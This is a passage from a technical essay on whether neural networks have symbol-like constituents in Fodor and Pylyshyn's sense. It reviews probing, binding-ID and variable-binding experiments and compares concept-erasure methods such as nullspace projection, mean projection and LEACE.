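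A probe for HORIZONTAL might only detect daxes. To check, Lovering and Pavlick divided the classes into *slices*, groups that differ in one property and share the other two. "Dax", "slup" and "surp" form one of the six slices for layout, one for each combination of shape and stroke. In the harder setting, they trained a layout probe on a single slice and tested it on the other 15 classes, so a probe that had seen only ovals had to find HORIZONTAL in pictures of rectangles and polygons. In the easier setting, they trained it on five slices and tested it on the three classes in the sixth. The probes did much better than chance in both settings.

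The held-out classes were new to the probes, but the full system had learned all 18 names. It had to, because no one could work out from other pictures that an arrangement of rectangles is called a "wug". The study therefore does not test whether a network can name new combinations, which is how researchers usually test for systematicity.

As written, the specification requires `has_concept` to return the right answer for every picture. In practice, Lovering and Pavlick measured accuracy, and in the modularity and causality tests they counted anything above 75% as high, a threshold they call arbitrary. It is also harder to reach for some properties than for others. Guessing gives 33% accuracy for layout and shape but 50% for stroke, so a probe has to close about five-eighths of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy for layout and shape, but only half of it for stroke.

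People found the pictures difficult. Lovering and Pavlick showed 150 online workers three examples of each class, asked them to name new pictures, and collected 1,500 answers. The most common answer matched the intended label 63% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The mistakes followed a pattern. For example, people often confused "gix" with "gip", which differ only in whether the edges are clean or fuzzy.

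This comparison between people and networks is unfair, since the training set had 1,000 pictures of each class, but it shows that the human in the grounding test is an imaginary one with perfect eyesight. Lovering and Pavlick argue that this is not a problem, because having a concept is separate from being good at recognising what it applies to. But if the two are separate, a network's excellent perception does not show that it has the concept.

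### The grounding test

A network could label pictures correctly for the wrong reason. If ovals covered less of the picture than rectangles, for instance, the network could tell daxes from blicks by the amount of empty space. Lovering and Pavlick prevented this with *minimal pairs*, pictures that differ only in the property of interest and whatever follows directly from it. They chose 1,000 random settings for the positions and sizes of the shapes, and drew each setting in all 18 combinations of layout, shape and stroke. A dax and a blick from the same setting have their shapes in the same places and cover the same total area, so the network can tell them apart only by the kind of shape.

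The networks named about 98% of these pictures correctly. Lovering and Pavlick then made the task harder by giving each class its own colour. In three versions of the training set, 90%, 99% or 100% of the pictures of a class had its colour. Any remaining pictures took the other 17 colours equally often. In the test pictures, colour was independent of class, so a network that had learned "dax means red" would do badly.

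All the networks got worse as the correlation rose, but the pretrained ones declined less. With a correlation of 99%, they still named 75% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 5.6% by guessing. Even when colour predicted the class perfectly in training, they classified by shape rather than colour about half the time. This is surprising because nothing in those training pictures could show that "dax" refers to the layout, shape and edges rather than the colour. A person who saw only red daxes might also conclude that "dax" means red.

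Lovering and Pavlick suggest that pretraining gave the networks a preference for shape over colour, and note that both ImageNet and CLIP involve language, as labels or captions. Their design allows another explanation, because they did not retrain the pretrained networks, so only the probe could learn from the coloured pictures. The other two networks could adjust all their weights to use colour. To separate the two explanations, one could train the pretrained networks further on the coloured pictures, or freeze a network that had learned only from uncoloured ones.

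### Why the errors do not count against symbols

Lovering and Pavlick argue that a system with explicit symbols could make the same errors. Their example is *naive Bayes*, a simple statistical classifier that multiplies together the evidence from each feature. They therefore reject the fall in accuracy as evidence that the networks had no concept of a dax, only a loose association between the word and various features.

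Suppose that such a classifier has to decide whether a picture shows a dax or a slup. Both are clean-edged ovals, so only layout and colour distinguish them. The picture shows a dax in the slup colour. In training, 99% of slups had that colour. The 1% of daxes that were not red were spread over 17 other colours, so only one dax in 1,700 had it. The colour therefore favours "slup" by 1,683 to 1. Suppose also that the classifier recognises a horizontal layout 999 times in 1,000 and mistakes a slup's layout for a horizontal one only once in 1,000. A horizontal reading then favours "dax" by 999 to 1. The colour evidence is stronger, so the classifier answers "slup", although it has an explicit symbol for HORIZONTAL and has applied it correctly.

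With a correlation of 90%, the colour would favour "slup" by only 153 to 1, and the same classifier would answer "dax". Its accuracy would fall as the correlation rose, much as the networks' did. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) similarly point out in *Break It Down* that a system that represents colour and shape separately may call a blue circle red if it has learned to expect red things and hardly ever blue ones.

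This argument is correct, but it makes success less informative. A network with 18 unrelated templates, one for each class, could label ordinary pictures very well without representing HORIZONTAL. If a symbol system can do badly on the grounding test while such a network does well, the test cannot distinguish them. Lovering and Pavlick accept that they need more refined criteria to do so. One could take the coloured daxes that a network calls slups and check whether `has_concept` still finds HORIZONTAL in them. If it does, the network represented the layout but gave more weight to the colour. The 2022 paper does not report such a check.

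### Order, artificial pictures and tools

The most serious limitation is that order makes no difference to a conjunction. HORIZONTAL, OVAL and SMOOTH give the same concept in any order, so the binding problem does not arise. A network could represent a dax by adding a vector for each property, and with suitable vectors it would pass all four tests. The same method fails for sentences such as "cats chase dogs". Lovering and Pavlick state that their tests do not cover this part of constituency.

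*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) gives an example of what is missing. From "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" one can infer that someone introduced Bill to Claire, and that Ann introduced someone to Claire. A symbol system reaches both conclusions by applying the same operation to different constituents. Testing a network for this ability requires concepts with distinct positions that different things can fill, and "dax" has none.

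Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, do test for order. They do not cite the 2022 study, but their approach is similar. They fine-tuned T5, a language model, to translate sentences into formulas that record who does what to whom. Each of their 96 sets of sentences includes one in which the two participants exchange roles, along with others that replace only the agent or only the person acted on. For each proposed explanation of the model's success, they look for the relevant information in its representations and then intervene on it. They then give one of four verdicts:

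- *Unsupported*: the tests did not support the explanation.
- *Present-only*: a researcher can recover the information, but there is too little evidence that the model uses it.
- *Causal-use*: the model also uses the information.
- *Undetermined*: the evidence does not justify any of the other verdicts.

The verdict for their T5 models was causal use of information about which word fills which role. The 2022 image networks come closest to the second verdict because they largely passed the type and modularity tests but failed the causality test.

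Lovering and Pavlick also used artificial pictures in their 2022 study, so that they would know each concept's constituents for certain. They describe this as giving Fodor the benefit of the doubt. No one knows the constituents of "cat" or "game" with that certainty. A network that learned "dax" as a single unstructured concept would fail the tests, even though Fodor thought people's concept of a doorknob was unstructured too.

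A third difficulty is that the test results depend on the researchers' tools as well as on the network. The same representation could fail with one version of `ablate` and pass with another. Lovering and Pavlick's method removes only information that a linear classifier can read, so they kept their probes linear too. They applied the method mostly to the network's final output and reported the results after removing a single direction. A failure might therefore come from the network or from the method, and they say they cannot tell which.

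Lepori and colleagues tried a different kind of ablation a year later. They trained networks to find the odd one out among four pictures, where the other three showed one shape inside another and touching it. They then searched for a small set of weights that could detect "inside" but not "touching", and switched those weights off. A network that handles the two properties separately should lose the first ability and keep most of the second. They found this pattern in many networks, for sentences as well as pictures, though most did not separate the two parts perfectly. The search for the right weights is itself a kind of training, so the results of this method, too, depend on both the network and the tool used to test it.

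Cao and Wang measured how often such tools mislead. They assembled 41 cases in which they already knew whether a model used the information in question. In 34 of them, it did not. Treating recoverable information as proof of use would have given the wrong answer in 13 of those 34 cases, and trusting interventions without further checks would have done so in 7. Their full procedure compares each effect with the effects of irrelevant interventions and rejects interventions that push the model into unnatural states. It was wrong in 1 of the 34 cases, recognised all seven cases of real use, and gave no verdict in 6 of the 41.

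The procedure was least reliable at distinguishing information that a model uses from information that it merely contains. In separate checks, Cao and Wang applied the procedure to two models they had built to contain role information without using it, and it identified only one correctly. They set their thresholds using models with known answers before looking at the results for the models they wanted to judge. Lovering and Pavlick did not do this for their 75% mark.

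## Does a network treat two occurrences of a concept as the same concept?

A symbol system has to treat every occurrence of RABBIT as an occurrence of the same concept to combine facts about rabbits that it picked up in different places. It also has to keep the occurrences apart to record that Ann's rabbit is white and Tim's is brown. Lovering and Pavlick's `is_token_of_type` test covers the first requirement. Research on language models since 2023 has mostly studied how a model keeps track of what belongs to what, which is closer to the second.

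### Why similarity is not enough

If turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that this inference requires "slower than" to mean the same relation in both premises. Lovering and Pavlick apply the same reasoning to "rabbits", which must also refer to the same thing in both premises.

Suppose Ann is 170 cm tall, the twins John and Jim are 171 cm and 169 cm, and Claire is 169.5 cm. Ann is shorter than John, and Jim is shorter than Claire. Someone who mistook the twins for one person would conclude that Ann is shorter than Claire, which is false. A system runs the same risk if its symbol for rabbits has similar but not identical meanings in the two premises.

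Mistakes from reasoning with similar symbols add up over many steps, even if, as a connectionist could reply, such reasoning usually works and people make mistakes too. If the middle terms match well enough in 99% of steps, and mismatches are independent, a 50-step chain has only about a 60% chance of avoiding them. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for a notion of similarity that would guarantee the conclusion whenever the premises are true, and said that nobody had proposed one.

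Smolensky argued that a symbol in a network changes with its context. In an example that Fodor and Pylyshyn quote, one finds the representation of coffee by comparing a can with coffee to a can without it. Comparing a tree with and without coffee, or a man with and without coffee, would give quite different results, presumably because the coffee is ground in the can, still beans on the tree, and a hot drink in the man's hand. On this view, the meanings of "coffee" have only a family resemblance.

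Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that people overestimate how much a word's meaning changes with context. A good book is good to read and a good rest leaves us refreshed, but in both cases "good" may mean that the thing answers to our interest in things of that kind. This is why we can know that a good flurg answers to the relevant interest in flurgs without knowing what a flurg is. So a symbol can have different effects in different contexts without changing its meaning.

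A vector that shifts with context may still have a part that stays the same. Suppose a network represents coffee as (5, 2, 0) when it is in the can, (5, 0, 3) when it is on the tree and (5, −1, 1) when it is with the man. The three vectors differ, but a unit that reads only the first number gets 5 every time. Similarly, the voltage that represents a 1 in a digital computer varies slightly from place to place, but any voltage within a certain range counts as a 1.

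Whether two similar vectors count as the same symbol therefore depends on how the rest of the system uses them. This is a good reply to the coffee example, but it only shows that a network could have stable symbols. To show that a real network has them, researchers still have to find the constant part and show that the network relies on it.

### A single detector for "vertical"

The `is_token_of_type` test looks for such a constant part. If "vertical" in a picture of ovals and "vertical" in a picture of rectangles are tokens of one type, a probe that learned from the ovals should also work, unchanged, on the rectangles. Lovering and Pavlick's probes learned from either one or five slices, the groups of classes that differ in a single property:

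| Classes used to train the probe | Classes used to test it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| either setting | the same classes | over 99% |
| one slice (3 classes) | the other 15 | around 75% |
| five slices (15 classes) | the remaining 3 | higher than with one slice |

All five networks did well on this measure, and Lovering and Pavlick conclude that the networks appear to represent each atomic concept the same way across contexts.

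The drop from 99% to 75% could count against that conclusion. It might mean that the network represents "vertical" somewhat differently in ovals than in rectangles. Or it might mean that the probe learned too narrowly, because training on ovals alone gives no information about which differences between vertical and horizontal ovals carry over to other shapes. Lovering and Pavlick favour something like the second explanation. They treat the amount of variety needed as a question about how concepts are acquired, which Fodor's criteria don't address.

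The better scores with five slices support them, since they show that a more widely applicable detector exists. But the test with five slices is also easier in another way. If the held-out slice contains polygons with clean edges, the probe has already been trained on polygons with fuzzy edges and on ovals and rectangles with clean ones, so only the combination is new. The probe trained on a single slice is tested on shapes that were not in its training data, and it gets about one picture in four wrong. If a system failed to recognise its own symbol that often, the symbol would be of little use in a chain of inferences.

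### How much of the work does the probe do?

Researchers train a probe on labeled examples, so the probe may be doing the classifying itself. A photograph contains enough information to tell cats from dogs, and a powerful classifier can extract it, but the photograph does not have the concept of a cat. Lovering and Pavlick deal with this by counting the probe as part of the system under test. This is consistent, but it means that a passing result applies to the network and the probe together.

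*Control tasks*, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, measure how much a probe can do by memorising. A typical language probe has to say whether each word is a noun, a verb and so on. In the control task, the experimenter gives each word an arbitrary label instead, so every "cat" might be a 3 and every "ran" a 7. The same kind of probe then has to learn these labels from the same vectors. The network's training could not have prepared it for these labels, so a high score must come from the probe's own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the real score and the control score the probe's *selectivity*. A score of 97% on the real task would be poor evidence that the network sorts words into nouns and verbs if the probe also scored 95% on the control task, but much better evidence if the control score were 60%.

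A control task for the pictures could divide the 18 classes at random into three groups of six. If a linear probe learned these groups as easily as it learned the three layouts, its 99% accuracy on familiar classes would mean very little. Its 75% accuracy on unseen classes is better evidence in this respect, because a probe that had memorised arbitrary groups would have no basis for placing a new class in one of them.

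The probe may still be assembling "vertical" from simpler information that the network merely passes along from the picture. One could check this by training the same probe on the raw pixels, or on the vectors of a network with random weights, and seeing whether it performs as well. But showing that the network itself treats the two verticals alike requires an intervention, which these controls don't provide.

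### Labels for what belongs together

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) strongly influenced experiments of this kind on language models. Its main task uses short texts that say people live in capital cities without naming the cities. For example, a text might say that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model then has to complete a statement about where one of them lives. It could have learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but it has to get the link between Bob and Thailand from the text.

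Language models of this kind are transformers, which keep a separate vector for each input token and update all of them layer by layer. Components called *attention heads* copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens to those of later ones. Because "Bob" and "Thailand" have separate vectors, something has to mark them as a pair.

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract label, which they call a *binding ID*. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds Bob's label and then looks for the country that has the same one. They also proposed that the label is itself a vector, which the model simply adds to the vector for the word:

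representation of "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + label of the second pair

They tested this on a version of LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They subtracted the first country's representation from the second's in many texts and averaged the results. The particular countries cancel out in the average, which leaves the difference between the two labels. Adding this difference to the first country's representation and subtracting it from the second's should swap their labels without changing the countries.

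In the example, "France" now has Bob's label. A model that looks up countries by label should therefore answer that Bob lives in Paris, although the text has not changed. Swapping the labels of the two names instead should have the same effect. If the two names swap labels and the two countries do too, Bob and Thailand match again, and the model should answer Bangkok.

| Labels exchanged | Predicted answer for Bob | Accuracy on the original answers (first person, second person) | Accuracy after adding random vectors instead |
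|---|---|---|---|
| none | Bangkok | 0.99, 1.00 | – |
| countries | Paris | 0.00, 0.03 | 0.98, 1.00 |
| names | Paris | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.98, 1.00 |
| names and countries | Bangkok | 0.97, 0.99 | 0.97, 1.00 |

The last row is the most convincing because the second exchange restored the original answers almost completely. If the intervention had only damaged the representations, two exchanges would have done more damage than one. Random vectors had hardly any effect, so the result depends on the direction of the change.

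This arrangement would meet both demands on a symbol system. The occurrences of "Thailand" in the first and second pairs would share the vector for Thailand, which makes them the same type, but have different labels, which distinguish them. The model can use addition to represent these bindings because the transformer keeps the words' vectors separate. If the model added all four representations into a single vector, exchanging the labels would leave the total unchanged, and the bindings would be lost.

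Feng and Steinhardt report that every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families uses such labels, and that labels taken from one task work in others. They also found a question-answering task in which a model used a different method.

Unlike variable names in a computer program, which are either the same or different, binding labels can be similar to varying degrees. Feng and Steinhardt found that the labels form a continuous space, in which weighted sums of labels also work as labels, and that the distance between two labels reflects how well the model can tell them apart. This may not matter with two people and two countries, but with twenty of each, some labels might be too close together for the model to distinguish.

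### What happens in longer lists

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested models on lists of up to 20 groups of items. Earlier researchers had concluded that models find the answer by its group's position in the list, but most of their evidence came from short texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed an intervention that distinguishes this explanation from two others.

In their example, the model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and has to answer what Tim loves. In a separate run it reads that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and has to answer what Ann loves. The researchers take the vector at the last input token of the second run, just before the model retrieves the answer, and put it in the same place in the first run. The model then has the first list to search but the second run's instructions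 for searching it. Its answer depends on what those instructions contain:

- If they contain the position of the group, which was second, the answer should be "jam".
- If they contain the name in the question, Ann, the answer should be "ale".
- If they contain a pointer to the answer itself, the answer should be "pie".

If the intervention has no effect, the answer should still be "tea".

Models used all three methods: position, name and pointer. In Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, position almost completely determined the answer when it indicated the beginning or end of a list of 20 groups. In the middle of the list, the name and the pointer had more influence. Position accounted for only about 20% of the answers there, and many others came from neighbouring groups.

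The pointer is the least obvious of the three. A transformer that reads "Tim loves tea" cannot pass information about "tea" back to the earlier word "Tim", so it cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by finding a "Tim" already marked with "tea". Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that it first retrieves a pointer to the answer and then follows it. To check that the vector contained a pointer and not just the answer, they used a second list whose answer, "cod", was absent from the first. The model did not answer "cod" when they transferred the vector at the usual layer, but it did when they transferred it one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word.

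They then built a simple mathematical model that combines the three kinds of information. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, its predictions scored about 0.95 against the probabilities Gemma gave to the possible answers. A model based on position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all the answers as equally likely. The same general pattern appeared in nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

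The answer "ale" is direct evidence that the model treats two occurrences of a name as the same name. The researchers took information about Ann from a list in which she came second, and the model used it to find Ann in another list, where she came first. To do this, it must have matched the two occurrences of "Ann". This matching happened inside the network and changed its answer, unlike the probe in the picture experiments.

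The positional information looks much less like a symbol system. A computer's memory addresses are just as exact in the middle of a list as at the ends. Fodor could attribute the models' errors in the middle to limited memory, since people also remember the beginning and end of a list best. But that defence works only if the models have an exact method that noise disturbs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found three overlapping methods, which give the same answer in ordinary text and different answers only when someone intervenes.

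### Following a variable through a program

The inference about rabbits needs a middle term that is the same in both premises. A very simple version of this inference appears in computer programs. If `b = 8` and `q = b`, then `q` is 8, provided that both occurrences of `b` are the same variable.

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on 450,000 programs of this kind. Each program had 16 lines that set a variable to a digit or to another variable, and a last line that named the variable whose value the network had to give. Finding that value took up to four steps, and the programs included other chains of assignments as distractions. The trained network answered over 99.9% of new programs correctly.

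Wu and colleagues looked for the parts of the network's vectors that best predicted the digit or the variable name on a line, and found 10 directions for digits and 26 for variable names. They then swapped only these parts between two programs. The network gave the expected new answer 92.17% of the time after a digit swap and 87.08% of the time after a name swap. So the network largely stores a variable and its value in separate parts of its vectors, and it uses both.

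One attention head took part in both the second and third steps of a chain. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the network represents variables similarly at different steps and in different places. An operation that works on any variable, wherever it occurs, is the kind of process Fodor and Pylyshyn required, one that responds to the structure of symbols.

The network learned this method in stages. At first it learned only to answer with a digit, which was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to give the digit from the first line, or sometimes the second, which raised its accuracy to 56%. It learned to follow the chains only later. When the answer is on the first line, the trained network often still copies the digit straight to the end without following the chain. It can therefore process two programs of the same form differently, depending on where the digit is. Fodor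 and Pylyshyn hold that inferences of the same form should involve the same operation, and this network meets that standard only part of the time.

The task also tests sameness much better than distinctness. If a program never assigns a variable twice, every occurrence of `b` has the same value, so a network that could not tell the occurrences apart would perform just as well.

### One word as two different variables

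Symbol systems can also put the same symbol in different roles. In "pen cow pen" the last word repeats the first, and in "cow pen pen" it repeats the second. Psychologists call these patterns ABA and ABB. The last word is "pen" in both, but it has role A in the first pattern and role B in the second.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama 3, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, handles such patterns. It saw two complete examples and then had to finish a third, with arbitrary words each time, and was right 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues then tested whether it represents A and B separately from the words. Here is a version of their test with one complete example instead of two:

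1. The model reads "pen cow pen, oak rum" and should continue with "oak", following ABA.
2. In another run it reads "cow pen pen, rum oak" and should also continue with "oak", this time following ABB.
3. The researchers copy the output of certain attention heads at the second "pen" from the second run into the first.

The two runs have the same copied word and the same correct answer. If the heads pass on only the word "pen", nothing should change. If they also pass on that this word is a B, the model should follow the ABB pattern in the first run and become more likely to answer "rum".

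Yang and colleagues found a fairly small set of heads in the early layers that had the predicted effect. They call these *symbol abstraction heads* because they turn words into something like variables. Heads in the middle layers then predict the next variable, and heads in later layers retrieve the word it stands for. When the researchers disabled the heads with the strongest effects, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. They had to disable nearly all the other heads in the same layers to get the same result.

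These variables are not quite the same from one example to the next, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would notice. The heads' outputs for two As were similar even when the words differed, but more similar when the words were the same. So the representation of A contains some information about the word that fills it. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others, and they note that people's reasoning also varies by subject. If they are right, an approximate symbol may be a better model of human thought than the exact one Fodor wanted.

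### When do networks develop shared variables?

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns and varied the training data. They computed the average representation of the third word in ABA examples and in ABB examples, and used the difference to turn an A into a B or the reverse. Their *flip rate* is the percentage of cases in which the network then gave the answer required by the opposite pattern. A high rate means the same change works for all words, as it should if the network has a single A and a single B.

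The rate depended heavily on the size of the vocabulary. Li and Webb measured it when each network first reached 95% accuracy:

| Words in the vocabulary | Number of patterns | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

The two networks with 100 words were about equally accurate, but only the one that had learned ten patterns showed clear signs of shared variables. Vegner and colleagues argue that success on a task is evidence of systematic representations only if the task cannot be solved without them. The ABA task seems to demand abstraction, since the words are arbitrary, but with a small vocabulary a network can evidently do without it. (The flip rate might also miss variables that the network stores in some other way, so a low rate is weaker evidence than a high one.)

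In another experiment, Li and Webb restricted some words to the role of A and others to the role of B during training. The flip rate was 98% with no words restricted and close to zero with every word restricted, though accuracy on new examples of the same kind stayed near 100%. When they reversed the roles, networks trained on 100 fully restricted words failed, but networks with much larger vocabularies still succeeded.

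The network's design mattered far less. A plain network without attention heads had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Even networks with small vocabularies developed shared variables if training continued long after they had learned the task.

Fodor and Pylyshyn asked what mechanism ensures that minds are systematic, and these results suggest that varied experience could be part of the answer. Fodor's reply to this kind of answer was that the world is much less systematic than thought is. The restricted words resemble such a world on a small scale, since each occurs in only one role. Networks with large vocabularies handled these words and those with small vocabularies did not, so his reply may hold only when the data are poor. However, these are small networks on artificial tasks, and Li and Webb found only the first of Yang and colleagues' three kinds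 of heads in them.

None of this shows whether networks can keep two tokens of one type apart within a single text. No person or thing appears in two groups in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lists, and Li and Webb also used different items for each pair in a similar task. A harder test would be "Ann loves tea from China and Tim loves tea from India", followed by a question about where Tim's tea comes from. The model would need to use the same concept TEA twice, with a different origin each time. A researcher could then swap the labels of the two teas and check whether the model answers that Tim's tea comes from China, while still treating both as tea.

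## Can one constituent be removed, and does behaviour change when it is?

Lovering and Pavlick removed one kind of constituent at a time from their networks' representations of pictures. They checked whether the other constituents remained and whether the networks' answers changed. The networks mostly passed the first test, `is_modular`, but all five failed the second, `is_causal`. Even when a probe could no longer detect the layout of the shapes, the networks kept giving names that fitted the layout.

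The first test comes from productivity. "John" can occur in "John loves Mary", "Joe loves John" and any number of longer sentences. A mind that builds such thoughts from parts must be able to remove JOHN and keep "__ loves Mary", with an empty place for Joe or anyone else. If removing JOHN also damaged MARY, the mind would need a different MARY for each person who loves her, and a finite stock of parts would no longer be enough to build every such thought.

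The second test comes from Fodor's condition that concepts are causes. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that if you change the symbols in a Classical machine, "the system behaves quite differently". If HORIZONTAL helps cause the answer "dax", a network that loses its information about layout should confuse a dax with a slup, which differs only in layout, but not with a blick, which differs in shape.

### Nullspace projection, step by step

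For `ablate`, Lovering and Pavlick used *iterative nullspace projection*, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, designed to remove information such as gender from representations of words. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to detect the concept. Its weights form a direction, w.
2. Remove the part of every representation that lies along w. For a representation x, this gives x − (x·w / w·w) w, where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results.
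3. Train a new classifier on the changed representations and remove its direction too.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always giving the most common answer.

Suppose that x is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1). Then x·w is 4 and w·w is 2, so the method subtracts 2 × (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1). The old classifier now gets 1 − 1 = 0, and it gets 0 for every other representation as well. (A classifier for three or more classes has several directions, and each round removes them all.)

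The repetition matters because several directions can carry information about the same concept. Ravfogel and colleagues say a single projection is not enough. After they ran 35 rounds on a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at detecting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network could still detect gender with 85% accuracy.

Lovering and Pavlick reported results after the first round because that round removes the most salient direction. They removed a whole property at once, such as all three layouts, rather than HORIZONTAL alone.

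### The two results

After the ablation, the accuracy of the probes for the removed property mostly fell to around chance, while the probes for the other two properties stayed accurate. The results varied more when the probes had learned from only one slice, and removing the layout then sometimes made ovals harder to detect. This counts against constituency, because an OVAL that is partly mixed up with VERTICAL could not combine freely with every other layout. Lovering and Pavlick thought the evidence was "hardly damning", since the overall pattern was as expected and the networks might just need more training.

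The first half of `is_modular` is easy to pass. The ablation removes a direction that a linear classifier uses to detect layout, and `has_concept` is also a linear classifier for layout, so it will probably fail after the ablation. The second half is more informative, because the method doesn't guarantee that shape and stroke will survive.

One of the passes is also doubtful. With CLIP's vision transformer, the layout probe trained on five slices did far worse than chance after the ablation. This counted as a pass because the test accepts any accuracy at or below chance. But a probe with no information about layout would be right about a third of the time, so one that does far worse must still be responding to layout in some way.

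In the `is_causal` test, all five networks still chose names with the right layout, shape or stroke far more often than chance after projection was used to remove that property. This happened with both ways of training the probes, and on both familiar and held-out classes. Further rounds of projection reduced accuracy for the removed property, but also for the properties that should have survived, which also counts as failing the test.

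### How a network can pass one test and fail the other

Let s be 1 for a horizontal layout and −1 for a vertical one, and let t be 1 for ovals and −1 for rectangles. Suppose a network represents each picture as (s, s, t), storing the layout twice. The layout probe uses the first number, and the classifier that names the picture uses the second and third. Erasing the first number leaves (0, s, t).

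| Classifier | Number it uses | After the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| layout probe | first | can only guess |
| shape probe | third | still correct |
| naming classifier | second and third | still correct |

This network passes `is_modular` but fails `is_causal`, even though its answers depend on the layout, because the researcher erased a copy of the layout that the naming classifier doesn't use. Lovering and Pavlick likewise concluded that `predict` and `has_concept` rely on different parts of the representation.

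It is not unusual for a representation to contain information that has no effect on the output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Yet a probe could tell past from present tense in new sentences. For the simplest network, the probe was 82.2% accurate, compared with 82.4% when the same kind of network was trained on both tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the networks' ready-made word vectors. In a related comparison, starting from random word vectors instead reduced the probe's accuracy on the simplest network from 84% to 60%.

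A more recent study, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), measured how much a probe and a model rely on the same features when the model judges statements true or false. Removing features that both relied on changed between 13% and 27% of the model's answers. Removing an equal number that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

The image networks must have used information about layout in some form, since they named ordinary pictures almost perfectly. The test does not show where that information was or whether it was a separate constituent.

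### Did a second copy survive?

A researcher can check for a second copy by training a new probe after the ablation. In the example, a new probe would find the layout in the second number. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, did this with small networks that process sequences. In one task, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. For one network design, a probe for odd or even scored 0.987 before the ablation, and a new probe scored 0.988 afterwards. Across all the tasks, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original score in 58 of 60 trained networks.

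Removing one direction had reduced these networks' accuracy by less than 5% on the odd-or-even task and on a task that involved tracking rearrangements. By the logic of `is_causal`, the networks did not use the information the probe had found. Jiang then kept removing directions until new probes did no better than chance, or until he had removed 100 of the 128 available. In nine of the ten combinations of task and network design, the networks lost between 78% and 98% of their advantage over chance. When he removed the same number of random directions instead, they lost less than 4%.

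This is strong evidence that we can infer little from a failure after one round about whether a network uses a concept. It does not show that the concept is a separate constituent, because Jiang did not check whether other information survived, and removing 100 of 128 directions would probably destroy much of it.

There is also direct evidence of duplication in language models. In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) studied Google's language model BERT, which represents each input token with 768 numbers. They estimated that the first half of those numbers contained 2.2 units of information about a word's depth in the grammatical structure of its sentence and the second half 2.6, but that together they contained only 2.7. If the information in the two halves did not overlap, the total would have been at least 4.8.

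Tucker and colleagues therefore trained probes with a random part of the representation hidden at each step, so that the probes learned to use every copy. They tested these on ambiguous sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", where both "was" and "were" are possible. Shifting the representation toward one reading should make the matching verb more likely. Shifts made with an ordinary probe for grammatical depth had little or no effect, but shifts made with the new probes had a much larger effect.

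### Better erasers

Later methods are less likely to leave a copy behind. *Mean projection* takes the average representation of each class and removes the direction in which the averages differ. In the example, the averages are (1, 1, 0) for horizontal pictures and (−1, −1, 0) for vertical ones, so they differ along (1, 1, 0). Removing that direction turns (s, s, t) into (0, 0, t), which eliminates both copies in one step and keeps the shape. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one such projection prevents linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and changes the other relations between words less.

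*LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, gives a mathematical reason for this. It proves that no linear classifier can improve on a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average representation. The proof measures success by convex loss, the kind normally used to train linear classifiers, rather than by the percentage of correct answers. The method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the representations. It rescales the data to vary equally in every direction, finds the part that correlates with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale, and subtracts it from the original representations.

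*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared the three methods on BERT by removing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, and measuring how well the model could still predict words. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% before anything was removed.

| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy without parts of speech | Accuracy after removing as many random directions |
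|---|---|---|---|
| nullspace projection | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

With nullspace projection, the model did even worse when it lost random directions than when it lost parts of speech, so the experiment could not show that parts of speech mattered. Mean projection and LEACE showed clearly that they did. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues supplied the correct parts of speech again, accuracy rose to about 97% with those two methods but only to 92% with nullspace projection, which had evidently destroyed other information too.

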